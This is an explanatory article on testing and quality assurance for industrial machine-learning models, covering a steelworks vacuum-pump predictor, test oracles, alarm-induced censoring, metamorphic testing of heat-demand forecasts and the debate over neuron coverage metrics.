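# Quality assurance of industrial machine-learning systems beyond conventional software testing

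## How software is normally tested, and what a trained model changes

Quality assurance of industrial machine-learning systems means checking that software containing a trained model does what a factory or utility needs, both when it goes live and for as long as it runs. A trained model is a function whose parameters a computer has fitted to data, rather than a programmer writing the rule by hand. Steelworks use models to predict how a furnace will behave, and electricity companies use them to forecast demand. The model is usually a small part of a larger program that collects sensor readings, stores them, shows results to operators and sometimes acts on the equipment.

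Software quality assurance (SQA) is the set of planned activities by which an organisation checks that its software meets its requirements. Testing is the best known of these activities. *Software Testing*, a chapter of the software profession's reference guide, SWEBOK, defines testing roughly as running a program on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite range of possible inputs, and verifying that it behaves as expected.

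### Testing a function that converts pressure

Suppose a plant has a gauge that reports pressure in millibar and a database that stores it in pascal. One millibar is 100 pascal, so the requirement is to multiply each reading by 100. A programmer writes a function to do this and calculates by hand that it should convert 1,013.25 millibar, standard atmospheric pressure, to 101,325 pascal. The result calculated by hand is called the expected value, and the method for judging whether an output is correct, here arithmetic, is called the test oracle.

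A unit test calls the function on its own with the known input and compares the result with the expected value. *Testing Overview*, Bender's account of testing practice at Google, gives the simple example of having a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and checking for −3. A careful tester adds edge cases, where faults tend to be more common, such as zero, the highest pressure the gauge can report, and a negative reading that no working gauge should produce. An integration test then connects the function to the actual gauge-reading program and database, and checks that the right value is stored in the right column. This test can fail even when the function is correct, for instance because someone has reconfigured the gauge to send values already in pascal.

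Months later a colleague edits the function so that it also accepts readings in torr. Rerunning the old tests after such an edit is regression testing, which *SWEBOK v4* describes as selective retesting to verify that a modification has had no unintended effects. Programmers now automate this where they can. *Continuous Integration* (Fowler, 2024) describes a practice in which a server detects each change a programmer submits, rebuilds the whole program and runs every test. If one test fails, the build fails. DORA's software delivery guide *Test automation* recommends that developers wait no more than ten minutes for the results.

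The method has a good record. Bender reports that at one point in 2005, the team behind Google's search server was withdrawing more than 80 per cent of its releases because of bugs that users noticed. The team's technical lead then required tests with all new code and had them run continuously. Within a year, the number of emergency releases had halved, even as the number of changes kept growing. This is a company's account of its own project, with nothing to compare it against, but the mechanism is easy to understand, because each test an engineer writes continues to protect everyone else's work.

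### A model that predicts a vacuum

The Swedish steelmaker Uddeholm refines steel by electroslag remelting, in which a steel electrode melts, passes through a layer of slag and solidifies again. The space above the slag has to be close to a vacuum, because any gas left there reacts with the steel. About once a day, a pump draws the air out of the furnace chamber in a cycle of up to 20 minutes. If the pressure has not fallen far enough by the end, experts inspect the furnace and the pump runs for another 20 minutes. Predicting the failure early in the cycle would save most of the time spent on a failed cycle.

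The physics is no mystery. Chatterjee and Hallin (2022), in *Testing of Machine Learning Models with Limited Samples*, start from a standard relation for the pressure P after a time T of pumping, which one can write as

P = F + (P₀ − F) · e^(−TS/V), where F = (Q₁ + Q₂) / S.

Here P₀ is the starting pressure (about 1,000 millibar), V the chamber's volume, S the pumping speed, Q₁ the gas that enters through leaks, and Q₂ the gas that comes off the inner walls. The pressure falls exponentially towards a floor F, and a leak or a weak pump raises that floor. If Q₁, Q₂ and S were fixed and known, a programmer could write the prediction as an ordinary function and test it like the converter. But the flows of gas in and out change all the time, so the company fits a model to past cycles.

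Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025) describe how this works in *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*. Sensors read the pressure every 100 milliseconds, which gives 1,200 readings in the first two minutes. These readings are the model's inputs, called features. The label, the true outcome that the model learns to predict, is the lowest pressure the cycle actually reached. During training, the XGBoost algorithm builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, until the predictions for past cycles come close to their labels. In operation, the model uses the 1,200 readings from a new cycle to predict its lowest pressure. If the pump is performing badly, an alarm alerts the maintenance team, who can stop the cycle with up to 18 minutes left.

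Two minutes is a compromise, because the error shrinks as the model sees more of the cycle. Bayram, Hallin and colleagues (2022) measured this in *A Drift Handling Approach for Self-Adaptive ML Software in Scalable Industrial Processes*, using coarser data from the same process, with one reading a second. An XGBoost model without any special correction missed the true minimum by an average of 31 per cent after one minute, 10 per cent after two and 2.5 per cent after three. The formula suggests that early predictions are worse because the exponential term is so large at the start of the cycle that the floor is hard to detect.

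Developers keep some labelled cycles out of training, as a held-out test set, to estimate how a model will do on cycles it has never seen. Chatterjee and Hallin had 203 cycles from one furnace, recorded between January and October 2021, and the customary 80/20 split leaves about 40 of them for the test.

Software engineers and machine-learning engineers use some of the same words for different things, which causes confusion. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (Felderer and Ramler, 2021) points out that software engineers test a program by running it to find defects, while machine-learning engineers test a model by measuring its performance on held-out data. "Regression" is even more confusing, because in machine learning it means predicting a number, as the pump model does, and in software engineering it means rerunning old tests.

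### Keeping the model in operation

Deployment means running a trained model on live data. Monitoring then compares the incoming data, and the true outcomes when they arrive, with the training data. Retraining fits the model again on newer data, and the new version replaces the old one. MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, is the set of practices and automated pipelines that run this loop. It extends the automated build used in ordinary software. *Industrial MLOps* (Rajashekarappa, Turanoglu Bekar and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field in manufacturing, lists core principles of MLOps that include version control for data and models as well as code, records of every training run, and continuous training and monitoring.

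An industrial model can run in three places. Chatterjee, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Assurance in MLOps Setting*, distinguish them by how far the data have to travel:

- On the device itself. Nothing leaves the sensor unit, so delay is smallest. The unit often runs on a battery with little computing power, which leaves little room for checks, and any retraining happens there too.
- On edge or fog computers, which sit on the plant's local network. They are slower to respond than the device but can combine readings from several machines.
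- In the cloud, on rented servers. Delay is greatest, computing power is practically unlimited, and the history of all connected machines is available in one place.

Most plants combine edge and cloud computing. Chatterjee and Hallin describe such a system at Uddeholm, where an edge computer near the furnace makes the predictions, while the cloud stores data from past cycles and trains new models. A new model that passes its tests is sent to the edge computer automatically in a container, a package that holds the model and all the software it needs. Retraining is scheduled every few months; Chatterjee and Hallin left for later a trigger that would respond to worsening predictions.

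### The question from 2022

Discussion of this arrangement begins with a paper by Chatterjee and colleagues from Karlstad University and Uddeholm. With partners in manufacturing and utilities, they identified five quality-assurance problems that industry faces in MLOps where conventional testing is not viable.

An automated check has to cope, without human help, with noisy sensors, outcomes that are far rarer than others, and live data that drift away from the training data. Some processes produce data faster than anyone can check them, and a growing plant keeps adding machines that differ from the old ones. The architecture of the computer network also matters, because every router and switch between a sensor and the program that checks its data adds delay, and attackers can flood any of them with traffic. For the pump, production data are scarce, because a furnace that runs one cycle a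 day yields only a few hundred a year, and each cycle used for training is lost to testing. European privacy law covers personal data, export controls cover defence data, and medical equipment has rules of its own. These rules differ between regions in ways that are hard to build into an automatic pipeline.

The list came from a collaboration rather than a survey or measurement, so it shows which problems one group of practitioners met but not how common each problem is. The remedies in the paper were designs. Rajashekarappa and colleagues found twelve published MLOps architectures for industry that met their criteria, of which only four had been tested in a real industrial setting. They put this paper, and Chatterjee and Hallin's, among six that describe a design for a particular environment without explicitly reporting such a test. Network delay and regulation would cause problems for any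 industrial software, whereas drifting data and scarce examples cause problems because the model's behaviour is learned.

### Five assumptions

Conventional tests work on the pressure converter because five things are true of it. All five are doubtful for the pump model.

1. Someone can state the correct output in advance. For the converter, arithmetic supplies it. For the pump, nobody knows the minimum until the cycle ends, and if the crew stops the cycle on the strength of the prediction, nobody ever finds out. There is also no exact value to hit, since a prediction half a millibar off may be perfectly useful. Felderer and Ramler observe that conventional testing treats any deviation as a defect to repair, whereas a system with 99 per cent accuracy fails about once in a hundred runs and its users accept that. A pipeline that rejects a build for one failure would never let such a system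 out.

2. The behaviour is visible in the code. Anyone can read "multiply by 100" and see what will happen. The most robust pump model in Chatterjee and Hallin's comparison was an ensemble of 496 decision trees. The program that evaluates those trees is a general-purpose library and would serve equally well for house prices. What makes it a pump model is the thousands of numbers inside the trees, and no programmer chose them.

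3. A finite set of checks generalises. If the converter is right at zero, at 1,013.25 and at the top of the gauge's range, it is right in between, because the same multiplication handles everything. Testers rely on this whenever they divide the inputs into classes and try one example from each. With a learned function, success on one input is weaker evidence about its neighbours. Felderer and Ramler cite adversarial examples, in which a change to an image or a recording that a person would hardly notice makes a model misclassify it badly. And the pump model has 1,200 inputs where the converter has one.

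4. Behaviour changes only when the code changes. This is why it makes sense to run the tests when a programmer submits an edit, and at no other time. Retrain the pump model on this spring's cycles, though, and it will behave differently with every line of code the same. Leave it alone and its predictions can still go bad, because the pump wears or a seal begins to leak.

5. A component can be tested apart from its surroundings. Bender's advice is that a test should carry everything it needs and assume as little as possible about the world outside. A model's accuracy, however, belongs to the model and its data together. When Chatterjee and Hallin trained an ensemble on real cycles from one furnace, its average error was 1.03 millibar on held-out cycles from that furnace and 1.38 millibar on a second furnace of equal volume and specification. The program was identical in both trials.

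Ordinary software also strains these assumptions, though less severely. SWEBOK notes that an input value is not always enough to specify a test, because a complex system may react to the same input in different ways. Any program that depends on a live database can also break even if nobody edits its code. A large program usually has a few parts with such problems, whereas the pump model strains all five assumptions in its central task.

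### What ordinary tests still catch

Conventional testing is still useful here, and the phrase "not viable" in the 2022 question is too strong if applied to the whole system. Felderer and Ramler note that the framework in which engineers build a model is itself software, so the classical measures of reliability, security and maintainability apply to it. They also apply to nearly everything else around the model.

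At Uddeholm, a program has to receive the readings, put them in order, send 1,200 of them to the model and pass the model's answer to an alarm. Engineers can write down what each step must do. Unit tests can show what happens when only 1,199 readings arrive, or when one arrives twice. Interface tests check that the sensor program and the model use the same message format. Delay can also be measured, and Bayram and colleagues timed how long it took to get from incoming data to a prediction when they evaluated their data-quality framework. Security tests can check who is able to install a new model on the edge computer or stop the pump, and a failover test shows what the operators see when the prediction service crashes mid-cycle.

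The converter belongs in this list too. Suppose a model was trained on the pascal values in the database, and an edit then breaks the converter so that millibar readings pass through unconverted. Every reading that reaches the model is now a hundred times too small. A model made of decision trees raises no error. It sorts the small values into the branches for low pressures and returns a prediction as usual, which may look plausible to the operator. At one cycle a day, it could take a week of monitoring before the prediction errors look suspicious. The unit test with the value 1,013.25 fails within minutes of the edit, before the new version reaches the furnace.

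## Deciding whether a model's output is correct

A test consists of an input, the program's output for that input, and an oracle that returns pass or fail. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni et al., 2025) defines the oracle as a function, O(d, S(d)) → {pass, fail}, where S is the system under test and d is an input. For the pressure converter, O multiplies by 100 and compares the two values. For the pump model, it is hard to say what O should be, and the complaint that a model "has no oracle" can mean several things.

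A team may struggle to decide whether a model's output is correct for three reasons. The first is that nobody has said what the model must do. Felderer and Ramler list missing specifications separately from missing oracles, because a learning algorithm works from examples and never needs a stated rule. The second is that the requirement is clear but nobody can check an output against it. "Predict the lowest pressure to within 1.5 millibar" is a clear requirement, but two minutes into a cycle no one can tell whether a prediction of 4 millibar meets it. The third is that the oracle exists but is noisy or late. At Uddeholm, a gauge shows the lowest pressure after 20 minutes, with some measurement error, and in other plants the true outcome takes weeks to arrive. A team should know which of these problems it has, because a testing technique cannot supply a requirement that the steelmakers have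 never agreed on.

Oracles can also be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses a weaker definition, in which an oracle is a tool that helps a tester decide whether output is correct but can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, measured the effect of a faulty oracle in a benchmark for AI agents. The benchmark's scoring function overwrote the agent's database with the reference solution and never restored it, so a program that scored each run afterwards was scoring the reference solution instead of the agent's work. With the fault corrected, the success rate over 4,320 runs fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent.

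### The argument that no unit test is possible

The problem of checking an output without knowing the right answer is older than industrial machine learning. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable programs", which people write to find an answer they do not have. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. In 317 it comes from a formal specification, and in 245 from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between outputs. Another 76 rely on obvious faults such as crashes, and 56 deal with having no automatic oracle at all. A trained model usually has no formal specification, and a bad prediction does not cause a crash, so most of the useful ideas come from the 245 publications that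 use other sources.

Applied to a model, Weyuker's point becomes an argument with three premises:

1. A company trains a model because nobody can write the rule that links input to output.
2. Without the rule, nobody can work out the expected output for a new input.
3. A unit test compares the actual output with an expected output.

It follows that nobody can write a unit test for the model's prediction on a new input.

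For the pump, the first premise is half true. Engineers know the equation for the falling pressure and lack only the current values of the leaks and the pumping speed. Even without those values, the equation rules out some answers. The third premise is true of unit tests but not of testing in general, because a test can check a weaker condition than an exact value. The second premise looks the most doubtful. People often know an answer without having a rule for it, as when an inspector recognises a scratched sheet of steel. For the pump, nobody needs to work out the answer. The crew can wait 20 minutes and read the gauge, which can serve as an excellent but delayed oracle.

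### When the alarm stops the pump

The objection holds as long as nobody acts on the prediction. Chatterjee and Hallin describe a fully autonomous setup, in which the software signals the pump to stop when the predicted minimum is too high, and another in which an operator sees the prediction on a screen and decides whether to stop the pump. In either setup, if the pump stops early, the cycle's true minimum is never observed.

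When an alarm stops a cycle, the log doesn't show whether that cycle would have failed. Suppose the pump starts 300 cycles in a year, and the model raises 40 alarms, each of which stops a cycle. The other 260 cycles run to the end, and 5 of them miss the target pressure. On the completed cycles, the model was right 255 times out of 260, or 98 per cent. But the log would be the same whether all 40 stopped cycles would have failed or only 10 of them. In the first case, the model caught 40 of 45 failures with no false alarms. In the second, it caught 10 of 15, and three-quarters of its alarms were false.

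The gauge shows missed failures but not false alarms, so the plant accumulates evidence for making the alarm more sensitive and none for making it less sensitive. The maintenance team's inspections help a little. Finding a leaking seal supports the alarm, but a team that finds nothing may have overlooked the cause.

Retraining makes matters worse. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) works out a simple case, in which a learner estimates average demand D but observes new demand only when it stays below a level A that the learner itself has set. If new observations get the weight ρ, the learner is aiming at

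μ = (1 − ρ)·E[D] + ρ·E[D | D ≤ A],

which lies below the true average E[D] whenever some demand exceeds A. Each update therefore pulls the estimate down, even from a correct starting point. The pump differs in detail. A model refitted only on completed cycles has hardly any examples of the early readings that used to trigger alarms. Decision trees then fall back on the nearest cycles they do have, and those mostly ended well. Alarms become rarer, bad cycles run to the end again, and the missing data return at the price of the failures the alarm was there to prevent.

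A related problem arises when a crew repairs the pump mid-cycle because of the model's prediction. The cycle starts badly but ends well, so the next model trained on it learns that such a start is harmless. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term "naive model replacement" for fitting a new model to such data, because the new model also learns the effects of the old one.

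A plant can recover some of the lost evidence by letting a random share of the flagged cycles continue. With 40 alarms a year, ignoring one in five would let 8 cycles run for at most 18 more minutes each, or about two and a half hours in total. Eight outcomes a year give a crude estimate, but that is much better than none. No plant would do this where an ignored alarm could wreck a turbine. Many models don't have this problem, because their predictions don't prevent the outcome from being observed. For example, tomorrow's electricity demand can normally still be metered after it has been forecast. The claim that no oracle exists is therefore too strong for forecasting in general, but it is about right for a model whose alarms prevent the outcome from being observed, once those alarms go live.

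### Partial oracles

A tester without a full oracle can still use one that decides some cases. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it passes is correct, and complete if it passes everything that is correct. A physical bound is complete but not sound, since an output outside the bound is certainly wrong, but one inside it may also be wrong.

Chatterjee and Hallin require every predicted pressure to be positive. They tested six models against this bound on 100,000 synthetic pumping cycles, built by mixing features of real ones. Five passed, but the sixth, a small neural network trained only on real cycles, predicted a negative pressure. That network had the smallest worst-case error of the six on held-out cycles from its own furnace, 2.34 millibar, but its worst error on the synthetic cycles was 124.54 millibar. A tighter bound is that the minimum for the whole cycle can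 never be higher than the lowest reading in the first two minutes. A tree model does not guarantee this, but a one-line check can enforce it on every live prediction.

Another approach is to compare the model with a second one. Davis and Weyuker called an independently written version of a program, whose outputs should agree with those of the first, a pseudo-oracle. With more than two versions, a majority can decide. For the pump, the second model might use a different learning algorithm, and the check would pass if the two outputs agreed to within a millibar. The weakness of this approach is that the models may make the same mistakes. All six models in Chatterjee and Hallin's comparison failed to capture cycles whose minimum lay far from the training average, and on the second furnace their worst errors all fell between 19 and 26 millibar. A vote among them could easily have confirmed a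 wrong answer on the cycles an operator most wants to know about.

Training a model to judge whether outputs are correct does not help much either. In *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026) tried an earlier tool of this kind on tests of ordinary code from projects it had not been trained on. Its verdicts were right 86.72 per cent of the time, but it caught only 2.95 per cent of the failing cases. Only 9.1 per cent of the cases were failures, so always answering "pass" would have been right 90.9 per cent of the time. The researchers' own tool caught 23 per cent of the failing cases, which they consider insufficient for dependable use.

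A tolerance defines how close a prediction must be to the true outcome, which is still needed for the comparison. Uddeholm's experts considered how much gas the steel can stand and allowed an average error of 1.5 millibar and a maximum error of 25 millibar. Many plants can base a tolerance on their control limits, the range within which they expect a measured quality value to stay, which is usually tighter than the customer's specification. If the limits are L and U, a team can require |prediction − outcome| ≤ c·(U − L) and choose a value for c, such as 0.1. A fixed tolerance doesn't account for how close the outcome is to a decision threshold. An error of 1.5 millibar doesn't affect the decision when a cycle ends 10 millibar below the threshold, but it can reverse the decision when the cycle ends 1 millibar below. It is therefore sensible to count separately the cases where the prediction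 and outcome fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

These pass/fail rules are also software and need checking. Chatterjee and Hallin's printed formula for the average error passes a model whose error is at or above the threshold and fails one whose error is below it. The rule works correctly in their results, so this is only a misprint, but the same mistake in an automated pipeline would release bad models and block good ones.

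### Metamorphic relations

According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998. The tester gives up on asking what the output should be and asks how it should change when the input changes in a known way. *Gimitest* (2026) gives the definition. For a program P and inputs x and y, a metamorphic relation is a statement

for all x and y: rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y)),

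where rᵢ relates the two inputs and rₒ the two outputs. Barr and colleagues' example is a program that computes eᵃ. Whatever the value of e to the power 0.3, multiplying it by e to the power −0.3 must give 1.

District heating offers a relation that any engineer in the business would accept. A heating company forecasts the next day's demand so that it can choose between fuels and, as *A Deep Learning Framework for Heat Demand Forecasting using Time-Frequency Representations* (2026) explains, run its network at lower temperatures. In the heating season, colder weather should not lower the forecast. Let x hold the inputs for one day, among them the 24 hourly temperatures in tomorrow's weather forecast. Let φ(x) be the same day with those temperatures lowered by 3 °C and everything else unchanged. Then for every hour

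f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) uses the same form for patients, with a higher age in place of colder weather.

Suppose the model forecasts 50 megawatts for seven in the morning at 0 °C, and 47 megawatts at −3 °C. With ε at half a megawatt, the 3-megawatt decrease fails the test. The tester doesn't need to know what the demand will be to conclude that at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong. One relation also yields many tests. Applying five different temperature drops to each of last winter's 180 days gives 900 pairs of forecasts to check, without any meter readings.

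Passing a metamorphic test proves much less than failing one. A model that answers 50 megawatts every hour satisfies the relation, and so does one that is always 20 megawatts too low. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) checked metamorphic relations against known correct answers on language tasks. In about 27 per cent of the test groups, the original output was wrong and the relation did not reveal it. In about 11 per cent, the original output was right and the relation exposed a fault elsewhere, probably in the output for the changed input. The rates for heat demand will differ, but there is no reason to expect the relations to reveal every wrong output.

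A relation can also be false. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) shows a V-shaped link between temperature and electricity load, with load lowest at 57 °F (about 14 °C). Above that point, cooler weather reduces the use of air conditioning, so a forecast that falls with the temperature is correct. Adding a condition to rᵢ fixes the relation by restricting the test to cases where both temperatures are below 14 °C.

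Even in January, a good heat-demand model can fail a test that lowers yesterday's measured temperature, instead of tomorrow's forecast temperature, and expects predicted demand to rise. Buildings respond to temperature with a delay because of their thermal inertia, as *Spatial Weather, Socio-Economic and Political Risks in Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2024) notes for electric heating and cooling, so a tester might reason that colder walls will need more heat. But yesterday's demand is usually an input too, and the test leaves it unchanged. Suppose that demand was 50 megawatts and tomorrow's forecast temperature is 0 °C. If yesterday was also at 0 °C, 50 megawatts is a sensible forecast for tomorrow. If yesterday was at −5 °C and demand was still only 50 megawatts, tomorrow will be milder, so the model should predict less than 50.

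Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, set four conditions for admitting a relation:

- It has a basis in physics or in the software.
- The changed input meets the preconditions of that basis.
- The boundary conditions, and the way of matching the two outputs, still fit after the change.
- The tolerance is larger than the numerical error of the measurement itself.

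The altered data for yesterday fails the second condition, because its temperature and demand no longer belong to the same day. In a fluid dynamics example, Li and colleagues rejected a conservation rule for incompressible flow because the air around the wing was compressible. They also planted ten faults in a flow model to see which relations would expose them. Renumbering the grid points exposed none, because none of the faults depended on how the points were numbered. A team therefore needs several relations, chosen to expose particular faults.

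Recorded data can also violate a sound relation. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) fits a curve of Texas electricity demand against temperature, with a tolerance band of two standard deviations on either side, and uses the band in training. The training years include February 2021, when Winter Storm Uri forced the Texas grid operator to cut off millions of customers. Metered load then fell in extreme cold because people had no power, although the demand remained. Before testing a load model against the rule that colder weather means higher load, a tester has to decide whether the model should forecast metered load or demand.

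### Who uses metamorphic testing

*From Untestable to Testable* names Meta, NASA and Google as users of metamorphic testing, and *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) adds Adobe. None of them is a factory or utility. The closest recent work, *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Jagadeesan Nair, 2026), comes from Boston Consulting Group and examines models that calculate how much each power station should generate. These models are fast approximations to an exact calculation called AC optimal power flow, which minimises cost subject to the physics of the grid.

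Many of the 13 relations concern how a grid is recorded. Listing its nodes in another order, or recording one generator as two smaller ones, doesn't change the grid. The tests covered two trained models that anyone can download and 15 configurations with random weights, which were used to show whether a design guarantees a relation before any training. All 17 violated at least six relations. The threshold was strict, an average difference of one millionth in the model's own units, but all 17 still failed at least four relations when it was a thousand times looser. In a summary across five grids, both trained models failed exactly the same relations as their random-weight versions, so training had not fixed any of the failures.

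Discrepancies in one of the trained models, GridSFM-Open, were traced to the code that prepares the data. One cause was an indexing bug, in which the program counted arrays instead of power lines. A held-out test set stored in the usual order would never have revealed it. Nobody has yet tested a repaired version, and inconsistent predictions do not prove that a grid operator would notice anything, because two different answers can both be physically possible. More consistent predictions can also be physically impossible. Training four models on transformed grids reduced the typical inconsistency in all four, but every prediction still broke the physical constraints.

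### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a plant with a perfect oracle for its held-out test set may not know which model to use. One training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this underspecification. In some of their experiments, the models differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the training. For example, eye-disease classifiers with nearly equal test scores differed in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

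The pump data contain a looser example, because the models also differ in their algorithm. Chatterjee and Hallin trained a Gaussian process, which predicts by interpolating between past cycles, on real cycles from the same furnace as their tree ensemble. On the second furnace, the Gaussian process had an average error of 1.28 millibar, against the ensemble's 1.38, so someone choosing by that score would pick it. But its largest error on that furnace was higher than the ensemble's, and its largest error on the synthetic cycles was 15.39 millibar, against 9.04 for the ensemble.

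The problem also arises in maintenance. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) warns that different models of when equipment will fail may lead to conflicting actions. This is harder for a maintenance planner to handle than a known error rate, because a random seed may determine whether a pump is serviced now or left until summer.

Low average error on held-out data is in effect an incomplete specification, and partial oracles can add to it. A heating company could train ten models that differ only in their random seeds, find that their errors are about equal, and drop those that forecast less heat for colder mornings. Betten and colleagues use disagreement between models to choose tests for software that learns by trial and error. They run a set of trained models on each candidate test and score the test by the share of models that fail it, provided at least one passes, which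 proves that the task is possible. The resulting tests exposed more weaknesses than tests chosen with a single model. But the method depends on the models failing different tests. It would discard a pumping cycle that all six of Uddeholm's models got wrong, treating it as unsolvable because none of them passed.

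## Reading and covering a black-box model

The checks described so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. Engineers who test ordinary software can also read its code and measure how much of it their tests run. Both practices assume that a program's behaviour is visible in its code. People who think this assumption fails for a trained model usually call the model a black box.

A black-box model can be closed, opaque or both. A model is closed if the plant never sees its parameters, because the supplier delivers it as an encrypted file or answers queries over a network. A model is opaque if the plant cannot tell what it will do even with every parameter available. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 studies, uses "black-box nature" to mean opacity, which it attributes to decision logic spread over many parameters. A better contract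 can give the plant access to a closed model's parameters, but that access does not remove opacity. Uddeholm's pump model, for example, is opaque even though the company has all its parameters.

### Code that always runs in full

A reviewer can find the bug in the pressure converter by reading the instruction "multiply by 1,000", but would learn nothing about vacuums from reading the general-purpose library behind the pump model, even if the library's code is flawless.

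Code coverage, the share of statements or branches that a set of tests executes, loses its meaning for the same reason. After the edit that added torr, the converter has one branch for millibar and another for torr. Tests that use only millibar give 50 per cent branch coverage, and the coverage report marks the torr line as untested. Full coverage wouldn't prove the converter correct, but a gap reliably identifies code that no test has executed.

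A few test inputs can execute all of a neural network's code, because the same few lines run for every neuron and every input. Each neuron is a small unit that multiplies its inputs by fitted weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured coverage in 15 networks that recognised digits or photographs, steered a car, or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code of every network but activated at most 33.1 per cent of a network's neurons, and no more than 1.5 per cent in the three photograph classifiers.

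### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed to count neurons instead of lines. For a set of test inputs T and a network with neurons N, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. If a picture of a red car activates five neurons in a network of eight, coverage is 0.625.

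It is hard to say what level of neuron coverage is good. Raising the activation threshold lowers coverage for the same tests. Coverage also varies between networks. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three digit recognisers, while the test set for PDF malware activated all the neurons in its networks.

The DeepXplore tool also generates tests. It starts from an input on which several networks agree and changes it step by step until one of them disagrees. At the same time, it tries to increase the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The networks act as pseudo-oracles for each other. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a picture of a road, but turned right into a guardrail when the tool darkened the picture.

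The tool found thousands of such failures, but the search could find plenty without counting neurons. In three trials on digits, adding the neuron term to the search raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and made the failing inputs more varied. It also reduced their number each time, for example from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues value the variety because hundreds of failing inputs can share one cause.

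### Does coverage track faults?

Many researchers refined the measure, and others asked whether a higher value meant anything. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 100 image classifiers and compared coverage with robustness, which is roughly how much an image has to change before the model's answer does. Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively with one robustness score, between −0.16 and −0.29. Retraining on tests that raised coverage didn't reliably make a model more robust either. They suggest this is because fixing a bug changes one part of a program, whereas retraining can produce what is practically a new model.

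*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the earlier evidence for coverage. Supporters had seen coverage rise when they added adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the model, but this had also made the test set larger. Under one refinement of neuron coverage, 5,000 ordinary images covered 58.53 per cent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83 per cent, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50 per cent.

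They then held the size constant and compared seven coverage measures across nine pairs of model and dataset. When the test sets contained only ordinary inputs, 45 of the 61 possible combinations showed no significant correlation between coverage and the share of inputs the model got wrong. Another 13 showed a weak positive correlation, 3 showed a negative one, and none showed a moderate or strong one. They point out that a good model makes so few errors on ordinary inputs that the test sets hardly differ in how many they reveal. The results are therefore weaker evidence against coverage in theory, but a plant with a good model would have the same problem, and coverage would not help it choose between test sets.

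A measure called surprise coverage did better. It compares the network's internal response to each test input with its responses to the training data, and counts how many levels of difference the tests reach. When the test sets included adversarial inputs, one version of the measure correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial inputs on five of the nine pairs. But the measure was sensitive to a single setting, the level above which an input counts as irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues lowered it, correlations of about 0.91 on digits dropped to between −0.23 and 0.08.

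*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, a replication by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), compared image classifiers retrained on misclassified pictures that raised coverage with classifiers retrained on misclassified pictures that did not. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). This does not prove that the two kinds of picture are equally useful, but three studies with different designs have now failed to find the expected benefit.

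One reasonable defence of coverage is that nobody should expect it to track faults. A test set of only rare cases may expose many faults and cover little. In ordinary software, coverage is mainly useful for showing a team what it hasn't tried, as with the torr branch. For neuron coverage to do this in a plant, an inactive neuron would have to correspond to an operating condition that an engineer could name and test. Pei and colleagues themselves note that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular task. Guo and colleagues still list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

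### When more tests lower the score

Yuan and colleagues introduced a later measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), in 2023. It avoids an arbitrary threshold by measuring how widely each neuron's output varies across the tests and how the outputs of different neurons vary together. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its output, which is the average squared distance from the mean. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, argues that NLC does not qualify as a coverage measure.

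In their example, two test inputs give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Two more tests give the outputs +5 and −5. The mean is still 0, but the variance is now (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, so adding tests has lowered the score by more than a third.

Yuan and colleagues had seen the problem and updated the score only when a new input raised it. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests are left out. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the test images 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. The lowest score was 0.84 to 10.42 per cent below the highest. A pipeline that blocked a release whenever coverage fell by 5 per cent could therefore block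 or release the same model depending on the order of the test files.

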